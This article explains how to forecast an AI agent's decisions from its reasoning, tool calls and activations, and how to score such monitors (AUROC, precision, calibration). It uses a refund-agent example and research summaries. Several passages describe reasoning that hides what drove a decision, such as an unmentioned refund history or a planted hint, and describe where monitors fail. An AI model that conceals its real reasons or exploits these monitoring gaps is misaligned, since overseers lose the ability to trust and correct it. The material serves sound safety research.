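# Forecasting an AI agent's final decision from signals during its deliberation

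## The decision to be forecast and the signals that precede it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools to do tasks such as writing software, booking travel or dealing with customers. Before an agent acts, it usually produces other material, such as written reasoning, database searches and questions to the user. Forecasting the agent's final decision means estimating what it will do, either from this material or from activity inside the model. The decision may be an answer, a refusal, a payment or any other act the forecaster cares about. Safety researchers want these forecasts so they can stop harmful actions, and engineers want them so they can cut short work whose result they can already predict.

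### A refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. After that, the agent may make an exception for an item that developed a fault. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund.

The agent reads the message and the policy, then writes in its reasoning that the answer depends on the delivery date, which the customer did not give. It calls a tool to look up the order. The record shows that the order was delivered 34 days ago and that the same customer has received four earlier refunds this year. The agent reasons again, then asks the customer when the fault first appeared. After the customer replies, the agent reasons once more and either calls the refund tool, which moves the money, or writes back to decline. This cycle of reading, reasoning, calling a tool, observing the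 result and acting is called the agent loop. A simple request may take two or three cycles, while a large programming job may take hundreds.

The kettle example is invented, but researchers test agents on very similar cases. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents get a written policy and database tools, and talk to a customer played by another language model. Seven of the fifteen tools in the retail version change the database, for example by returning an order. A call to one of these seven is the kind of act worth forecasting, and calls to the other eight mostly serve as signals before it.

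Each signal in the refund run has a different audience:

| Signal | In the refund run | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and questions | "When did the fault first appear?" | The customer, the shop and whoever runs the model |
| Tool calls and their results | The order lookup; delivery 34 days ago; four earlier refunds | The shop and whoever runs the model |
| Reasoning trace | "Past 30 days, so it depends on the fault" | Whoever runs the model, and the shop if the provider passes the text on |
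| Activations | Numbers inside the network at every word | Only someone with access to the network itself |

The customer in τ-bench also cannot see the exchanges between the agent and its tools. The shop sometimes sees only a summary of the agent's reasoning, because that is all some companies that rent out models return. These differences affect how well anyone can forecast the agent's decision. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, compares monitors, which are people or second models that read an agent's text or actions to predict or judge its behaviour. It reports that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform those that see only the actions.

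A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice of token depends on everything written so far. The trace can therefore shape the decision, but it may not mention everything else that did.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, or piece of text. Each of the network's many layers produces a new list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. Individual numbers may not mean anything to a human reader.

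A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, here the final action, from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is p = σ(w·x), where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes of this form to forecast whether a model would call a tool. The forecasts were already accurate before the model had written any reasoning.

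### Why the forecast is a probability

The prefix, h, is everything the agent has written and done up to a given moment, along with the replies it has received. The final action is one of a fixed list, which for the kettle might be grant, deny or hand over to a human. The forecaster's task is to estimate, for each action a on the list,

P(final action = a | h),

the probability that the run ends in a, given the prefix. A forecaster who sees only part of h, as the customer does, has to make the same estimate from less.

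Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give this quantity an exact meaning for models that reason and then answer a question. Take every way c in which the reasoning could continue from the prefix, weight each by its probability, and add up the chances of ending at a:

P(a | h) = Σ P(c | h) × P(a | h, c), summed over all c.

There are too many possible continuations to list, so researchers estimate the sum by resampling. They run the model many times from the same prefix and count how often it reaches each decision. If the refund agent is run 100 times from just after the order lookup and denies the refund in 62 of those runs, the estimated probability of denial is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.05.

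For an agent, the continuations also include events the agent does not control. Suppose the agent asks a customer when a fault appeared. Half of customers in this position say it appeared in the first week, and the agent then grants the refund with probability 0.9. The other half say it appeared yesterday, and the agent grants the refund with probability 0.1. When the agent asks, the probability of a refund is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Full access to the network would hardly improve this forecast unless earlier messages hinted at the reply. Once the reply arrives, the forecast becomes 0.9 or 0.1.

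Runs also diverge when the outside world behaves identically. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally draws one at random, so a single different word early on can change the reasoning that follows. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but some variation remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to rounding in computer arithmetic, changes in the number of requests a server processes together, and the order in which chips carry out operations.

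The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It measured outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, so some of their variation may come from random sampling.

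The older τ-bench results show that variation between runs is uneven across tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have solved only about 2% of tasks all eight times. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A forecaster should expect the same mixture in decisions, with some nearly certain from the start and others undecided until late in the run.

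Those figures measure success, but a model's choices can split just as evenly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts they went on to study, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. They chose those prompts because the answers varied, so the figure does not show how common such splits are.

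Uncertainty usually shrinks as a run goes on. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a small grid by choosing among four directions. At many points they cut off its reasoning and made it choose at once, a method called forced answering. The direction the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and 0.92 in the last quarter.

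### Choosing, succeeding and explaining

Forecasting what an agent will do is different from forecasting whether it will do well. A forecaster may be sure that the refund agent will deny a request without knowing whether the policy supports the denial. Success also depends on an answer key, which can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. On those 26 tasks, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better than on the full set. Part of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from the key marking correct actions as failures.

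Much of the published work forecasts whether an agent will succeed, and its results do not carry over to forecasts of what an agent will choose. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made ten attempts at each of two programming tasks. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Someone who knew only those two rates could correctly forecast 18 of the 20 outcomes, but could not tell which attempt at a given task would fail. Forecasts of choices can have the same problem. If the shop's agent denies most late requests, a forecast based on the delivery date alone can be accurate without using anything from the agent's deliberation.

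Knowing what an agent believes is not enough to predict what it will do. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. These cases are only an illustration, but they show why a forecaster has to test signals against the action the agent takes.

Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reports what actually produced the decision. Reasoning can predict a decision without being faithful. For example, the refund agent might write, just after the customer's reply, "Delivery was 34 days ago and the fault only appeared yesterday, so I will decline." Anyone who reads this will forecast a denial and will probably be right. The shop then reruns the case many times with one change, a record that shows no earlier refunds, and the agent mostly grants the refund. The four earlier refunds had tipped the decision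 toward denial, but the agent never mentioned them in its reasoning.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define faithfulness. After a detail is added to the input, the new explanation is faithful if it mentions the detail exactly when the detail changes the decision. In the paper's example, a model judges that Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, is generous. If inserting the word "secretly" flips the judgement, a faithful explanation must mention the secrecy. When an agent's decisions vary between runs on the same input, one flip is weak evidence that the detail caused the change, so the comparison needs many runs both with and without the detail.

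Macar and colleagues demonstrated that a model's reasoning can be predictive but unfaithful. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each trace under the same question with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer. The text thus became more predictive of the answer without revealing the source of the bias. Because the researchers selected only traces that did not mention the hint, the experiment cannot show how often the model leaves it out.

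*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if reading it helps people forecast the model's answers to similar questions. The refund example is compatible with this definition. The agent's stated reason predicts the denial in its own run, but it also wrongly implies that a customer with the same late fault and no earlier refunds would be denied.

Reasoning can also be accurate about the cause but come too late to be useful. Lead time is how long before the final action a forecast comes, measured in words, steps or share of the run. If the agent mentions the four refunds only in the sentence before it sends the denial, the forecast has a lead time of a few words. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that text can lag well behind the model's internal state. On fairly easy exam questions, probes and forced answering revealed the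 final answer much earlier than a monitor reading the trace could. They instructed the monitor to abstain until the text pointed to an answer, which probably explains some of the gap.

### What the forecasts are for

Safety researchers most often discuss using forecasts to stop harmful actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warns that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. At the shop, the safeguard might hold any large refund until an employee has looked at it. The forecast has to arrive before the shop pays the refund, and a false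 alarm wastes an employee's time and frustrates the customer.

Monitoring models through their reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from indirect measures, that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

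Forecasts can also save computation. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning once a probe predicted the model's answer with high confidence, which cut the text generated by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on a harder set, with similar accuracy. This works because the probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Abandoning runs that look likely to fail requires predicting whether they will succeed. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, deciding how much of the budget to allocate to each task did better than only aborting runs midway.

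Auditors examine a run after it has ended, so they care far more about faithfulness than lead time. Suppose the shop wants to know why its agent refused to refund the kettle. If the trace mentions only dates, the shop will check the 30-day rule when it should check the refund count.

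## Testing whether a signal predicts the decision

A signal from an agent's deliberation predicts the decision if it separates runs that end one way from runs that end another. To test this, researchers collect finished runs, compute a score from the beginning of each one, and compare the scores with what the agent did. The usual measures are AUROC, precision and calibration. A forecaster can do well on all of them without using any information from the deliberation, so the results are hard to interpret without a simple baseline for comparison.

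### Ranking runs with AUROC

Suppose the shop runs the kettle request five times. The agent denies the refund in three runs and grants it in two. Just after the order lookup in each run, a monitor reads the trace and scores how likely a denial is. It gives the denied runs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the granted runs 0.6 and 0.2.

Pairing every denied run with every granted run gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The denied run has the higher score in five of them, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, here 5/6 or about 0.83. Ties count as half:

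AUROC = P(positive scores higher than negative) + ½ P(tie),

where a positive is a run that ended in the action of interest. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to run backwards.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the monitor halved every score, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its predicted chance of a denial would never exceed one half, even though the agent denied three requests out of five.

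### Alarms for rare actions

To act on a score, the shop has to pick a threshold and treat every score above it as an alarm. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the action happens.

Say the refund agent pays back more than the purchase price in 1 of every 1,000 runs. A monitor catches 95% of these overpayments and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 overpayments, and the monitor flags 95. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 999. So 95 of 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate π, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f,

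precision = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

If the monitor caught every overpayment, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise precision to 49%. For rare actions, nearly all the gain in precision comes from reducing false alarms. The low precision doesn't show up in AUROC, which is 0.97 for this monitor if the alarm is treated as a score of one or zero.

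Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, is even less informative here. The monitor is right in 99.0% of runs, but always forecasting a normal payment, the most common action, would be right in 99.9% and catch no overpayments. Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on how long a check takes and how much money an overpayment loses. The shop would check between eleven and twelve refunds for each overpayment it caught, which may be worthwhile if a check takes a minute.

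### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if the action follows about 70% of the time when the forecast is 0.7, and likewise for every other value. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the action followed. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

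Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (F − Y)², where F is the forecast and Y is 1 if the action happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the base rate p every time has a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of p(1 − p), even though the forecasts do not distinguish one run from another.

A constant forecast of the base rate is a useful baseline for real results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model acting in a simulated household to state, with every action, its chance of completing the task. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the training reward, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The untrained model's stated confidence averaged 47.5%, but only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs. Forecasting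 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054, so the trained models did slightly better than a constant forecast, or no better. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the model learning the base rate.

### What a signal has to beat

The easiest baselines to beat are always predicting the most common action and predicting the base rate. A forecaster that is given the task but nothing the agent does is harder to beat. In the refund case, this forecaster gets the customer's first message, the policy, and a record of how the agent decided similar requests. If it predicts the decision as well as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, the reasoning has not improved the forecast.

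Tests should include a baseline that uses only a step's position in the run. In Hathidara's household simulation, failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, so a late step usually belonged to a failure. Over all steps, ranking them by how early they came gave a better AUROC than the untrained model's confidence, and matched or beat the confidence of every trained version. Over the first three steps, this baseline's AUROC fell to 0.50, while the trained models' confidence still scored between 0.74 and 0.79.

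Knowing which model is acting can also help predict the outcome. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined programming runs by seven models, each of which tried every task once. They took pairs of runs on the same task in which one model failed and another succeeded. Predicting failure from each model's overall failure rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 on these pairs, compared with about 0.61 for monitors that read the runs. The monitors ranked most pairs correctly when the weaker model had failed, but scored only 0.42 when the stronger model had failed. Apparently, the monitors had learned to recognise the models by their style of work.

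### Separating the run from the task

The most thorough test of the task-only baseline is the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. Their two tasks described earlier, an easy one solved in nine of ten runs and a hard one solved in one, both come from the web framework Django. A forecaster that never looks at a run gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

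| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

If each tie counts as half, the AUROC pooled over all runs is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs of runs from the same task. All are ties, so it is 0.500.

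Any pooled AUROC splits the same way:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the Django example w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. For one set of 500 tasks with ten runs each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated a w of about 0.0007. A monitor that went from guessing to perfection within every task would raise its pooled AUROC on that set by only 0.0003. In the large single-model sets they studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared runs of different tasks.

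They tested how much this matters on public records of repeated runs. The largest set held 80,036 programming runs by three Llama models. Another held 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, and a smaller one covered 17 models in ten fields. On the Llama runs, they compared a monitor that read the first few turns with a forecaster that knew only how often the same model had failed the same task:

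| Forecaster | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only, no view of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The forecaster in the last row needs results from earlier attempts, which a shop would not have for a new kind of request. On the 17-model set, two cruder pieces of information, the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject label, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, higher than the monitors that read the runs achieved.

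EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, had the same weakness as the study's own monitors. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC at that point was necessarily 0.500, because nothing yet distinguished one run of a task from another, and after one step it was between 0.49 and 0.52. The early monitors in the study usually had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, and probes on the model's activations did no better on average.

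In customer service, too, the task itself helps predict a run's outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined results from τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench tests described earlier, and scored each run by the outcomes of other runs of the same task. In the typical combination of field, model and configuration, these scores gave a pooled AUROC of about 0.855 without using any messages. They did not test monitors within tasks on this benchmark, so the evidence that the early signal is weak comes mainly from programming.

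A within-task AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the monitor missed a predictive signal in the prefix, or that there was none to find. If, after five turns, ten runs of a task are still equally likely to fail, and later random choices determine which ones do, no forecaster can rank them better than chance. Resampling continuations from each run's prefix can distinguish the two cases. If continuations from one prefix fail much more often than those from another, the prefixes do differ, and a better monitor could in principle use the difference.

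These studies also forecast success, and a choice may be easier to forecast. An agent can write "I will decline this refund" well before it declines, but it has no way to know whether its bug fix will pass hidden tests. The shop should still apply the same check by running one request many times and comparing the runs that end in a denial with those that end in a refund.

### The same pattern in written reasoning

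Signals from models that solve problems by reasoning alone can also reflect the task rather than the attempt. Several earlier studies had reported that probes could predict whether an answer would be correct, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, sometimes from the first few tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tried to match those figures without reading any reasoning. It scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers using the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

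Bulut then rebuilt the closest earlier experiment on data with 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. A probe of the model's state after four tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe scored 0.496. Its within-problem score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The original experiment used a single attempt per problem, which makes w zero, so even a perfect pooled AUROC could not show that its probe had learned anything about the attempt.

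A probe trained to ignore differences between problems detected some information about the attempt, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The result covers only one small model and mathematics, so it does not rule out stronger early signals in other models or subjects.

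Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar division in a different signal, the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. Across five models, these probabilities were better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at identifying which answers to a given question were correct. Information about the question appeared early in the text, while the weaker information about the answer appeared mostly near the end. They used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate and late certainty to weight the votes among them. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% and generated 82% less text.

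### How early the forecast comes

A monitor's AUROC depends on lead time, so researchers report results at several fixed points in the run instead of giving a single figure. The shop needs to know how well the monitor predicts the decision after the order lookup, after the question and after the customer's reply, and which of these points leave time to hold the payment.

Predictions usually score better later in a run, partly because short runs have ended by then. This changes the set of runs being scored, which can raise the score even if the signal is no stronger. In the Llama data, fewer than half the runs were still going after 20 turns. To rule out this effect, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC in this fixed group still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal does get stronger.

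Placing test points at a percentage of the run causes a different error, because their position depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata and got an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn where the monitor had read about the same amount. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the monitor's apparent skill had come from information about the future. Percentages are a fair way to describe lead time afterwards, but a live monitor has to work from the number of turns or tokens so far.

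*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same curve in 147,002 programming runs. After 20,000 tokens, 88% of runs in the main set had already executed tests and a third had edited code, but the within-task AUROC was still about 0.50. It reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going, so even this weak signal came too late to use on most runs.

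Stronger models may be harder to forecast. Across the 17 models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The comparison used only 1,000 same-task pairs in total, so each model's figure is rough, but the Llama models followed the same trend.

### Scoring a forecast that changes

A monitor normally revises its forecast as the run goes on. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score for the whole series of forecasts. They compare each one with the final outcome and take a weighted sum:

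score = Σ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y), summed over the steps t = 1 to T.

Here Fₜ is the forecast at step t, Y is the outcome, and S is a scoring rule such as the squared error. The evaluator fixes the weights wₜ in advance. By default they decline steadily, wₜ = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)), so early forecasts count most. Over three steps the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Suppose a monitor puts the chance of a denial at 0.4 after the customer's first message, 0.6 after the order lookup and 0.9 after the reply about the fault. The agent then denies the refund. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, and the weighted total is 0.235. A constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. The monitor's last forecast was nearly right, but its total is only slightly better than 0.25 because its first forecast put the chance of a denial below 0.5.

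The rule S has to be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Squared error meets this condition. If the true chance of a denial is q and the forecast is F, the expected error is

q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)²,

which is smallest when F = q. Because this holds at every step, the best strategy is to report the current probability each time, even if it goes up and then down. Raghu and colleagues prove that this fails for some common shortcuts. Scoring only the average or the lowest forecast of a run can favour a forecaster who misreports.

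Raghu and colleagues' experiments forecast success, but Y can stand for any action. In one experiment, a model gave its confidence at each step of 201 customer-service runs, nearly always as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. The researchers rescaled these numbers to fit the actual success rates. Rescaling changed AUROC by only 0.01, but it improved the score along the run by 5.67 units under a logarithmic rule that severely penalizes confident errors. Before rescaling, the confidences scored far worse than always forecasting the base rate, and afterwards they scored only 0.008 better. The model's confidence was therefore badly scaled, and even after correction it contained almost no information about success.

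Runs that never finish need separate treatment. In an online-shopping test, 145 of the 308 usable runs hit the step limit before producing an outcome. They averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for completed runs, and probably included the harder tasks, so dropping them would make the test easier than real use. Raghu and colleagues provide a version of the score for such runs, but it requires the cut-off to be unrelated to how the run was going. A monitor that stops suspicious runs breaks this condition. Once the shop starts blocking refunds, it can't see what the agent would have done in the blocked runs, so it can't measure false alarms from those runs alone.

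### When acting on a good forecast makes things worse

An accurate forecast can still do harm if the response to it disturbs the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context.

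On HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the interventions never helped. The success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid its actions. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost nothing in the best configuration and about four points in the worst. The 0.94 is pooled from 21 test tasks, so differences in task difficulty may account for part of it. Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because success would have risen by only four to eight points even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail.

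Vasudev and colleagues explain the results by counting recoveries and disruptions. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Let r be the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds has many good runs to spoil and few bad ones to rescue. In the HotPotQA runs, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and the critic drove it to try something else.

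The same formula predicts when intervention should help. In a pilot on 50 household tasks, an agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula predicts a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The value of d probably overstates how disruptive the critic was. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will often fail on a second attempt even without a critic, and a comparison of single runs counts that failure as a disruption. The net change avoids this bias because it also counts lucky recoveries, which offset these failures.

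Stopping a run early carries a similar risk, since some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with simulated monitors of known quality to find out how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. Their baseline policy already spent more of its budget on the more promising tasks. Adding early stopping after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

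Knowledge of the tasks helped much more. On another set of 500 tasks, with a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that chose which tasks to work on solved 162, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's advantage, because the policy was given each task's average token use in advance.

Restarting a doubtful run does not help if the new attempt starts from scratch. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated stopping the lower-scoring half of active runs at 20,000 tokens and restarting them, with 75,000 tokens allowed in total. On their main set, this solved 41.5% of tasks, against 46.2% when the agent continued. Restarting may work better if the new attempt keeps the earlier work. They cite a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which raised its success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% by passing the abandoned run's code edits to the new attempt, compared with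 66.8% when it restarted without them.

The shop can avoid most of this by holding a suspicious refund for an employee to review, because a hold doesn't affect the agent's reasoning. Precision is then the most important measure. If the shop would rather warn the agent during its deliberation, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the warning.

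## Forecasting from the written reasoning

A text monitor forecasts an agent's decision from what the agent writes. It doesn't need access to the agent's neural network, so it is the simplest forecaster to add to an existing system. Its forecasts are most accurate just after the agent states a decision, when little time is left to use them. To forecast earlier, the monitor has to infer the decision from unfinished reasoning.

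### From a partial trace to a forecast

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order and is still reasoning. A monitor at the shop would receive the refund policy, the conversation, the order record, the reasoning so far and the list of possible actions. It would then give a probability for each action, name a single action, or abstain.

The instructions have to ask what the agent will do, because a reader can easily slip into working out what it should do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a language model's answers and told them to set aside their own view of the correct answer. The best wording can also depend on the reader. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, tried three versions of each request before using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as readers. On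 one of their two tasks, the two models did best with different versions.

Early in a trace, the text may contain no sign of a decision. It may also mention an option without leaning towards it:

| Reasoning so far | Last option mentioned | Reasonable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "I need the delivery date first." | None | Abstain, or give the usual rate of denials |
| "I could grant this as an exception for the fault." | Grant | Still open |
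| "Past 30 days I would normally deny. I could grant an exception, but the fault only appeared yesterday." | Grant | Leaning towards denial |
| "I will decline and explain the policy." | Deny | Denial |

A program that picks the last option mentioned would forecast a refund from the sentence about yesterday's fault, although the reasoning supports the opposite decision.

A monitor's measured accuracy depends on how abstentions are handled. Suppose a monitor commits to a forecast in 60 of 100 runs and is right in 54 of them. Its selective accuracy, which counts only the runs where it commits, is 90%. If abstentions count as errors, its overall accuracy is 54%. If it instead fills in the other 40 runs by guessing the agent's most common decision, and 24 of those guesses are right, its overall accuracy is 78%. The traces are equally informative in each case, so a comparison between two monitors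 is fair only if both follow the same rule about abstaining.

Sometimes waiting for more text doesn't help, because the trace never mentions the choice. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for an alternate-history timeline in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 traces, it planned the timeline's geopolitics but wrote nothing about how it would portray Wilson. A monitor reading those traces would have no warning that the model was about to ignore the request.

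A text monitor also has to beat forecasts that don't use the trace. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents built on 17 models chose between two products in an online shop, writing out their thoughts before each action. Changes to prices, ratings, viewing order or promotional messages shifted how often some agents chose a product by more than 90 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 points for 30 human participants. Someone who saw only the two product pages could therefore forecast many of the agents' choices.

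### A stated decision and the action that follows

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to find out where an agent's behaviour stops matching what it writes. It split the path to an action into two steps. In the step from reasoning to conclusion, the agent states a decision, which might not follow from its reasons. In the step from conclusion to action, the agent acts, and might not carry out that decision. The refund agent takes the first step when it goes from "the fault appeared in the first week" to "I will grant the refund", and the second when it calls the refund tool.

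Three models each played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players repeatedly choose to fold, check, call or raise. Each table had four copies of the same model with different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step, write its decision on a separate line after the tag "DECISION", and then give its action on the last line in a format the game software could read. Wang compared the tagged decision with the action. For contrast, Wang also used a simple parser that guessed the conclusion from phrases in the reasoning such as "should raise".

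| Model | Mismatch with parser | Responses the parser could read | Mismatch with tag | Responses with a readable tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | Under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

The parser made Haiku appear to contradict itself about one time in four. Wang attributes most of these apparent contradictions to parser errors. The models often mentioned several possible actions before settling on one, and the parser frequently picked the wrong one because it took the last matching phrase. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the parser had almost nothing to read. The model also ended many responses before writing the tag, and its 1.4% figure covers only the responses that included the tag.

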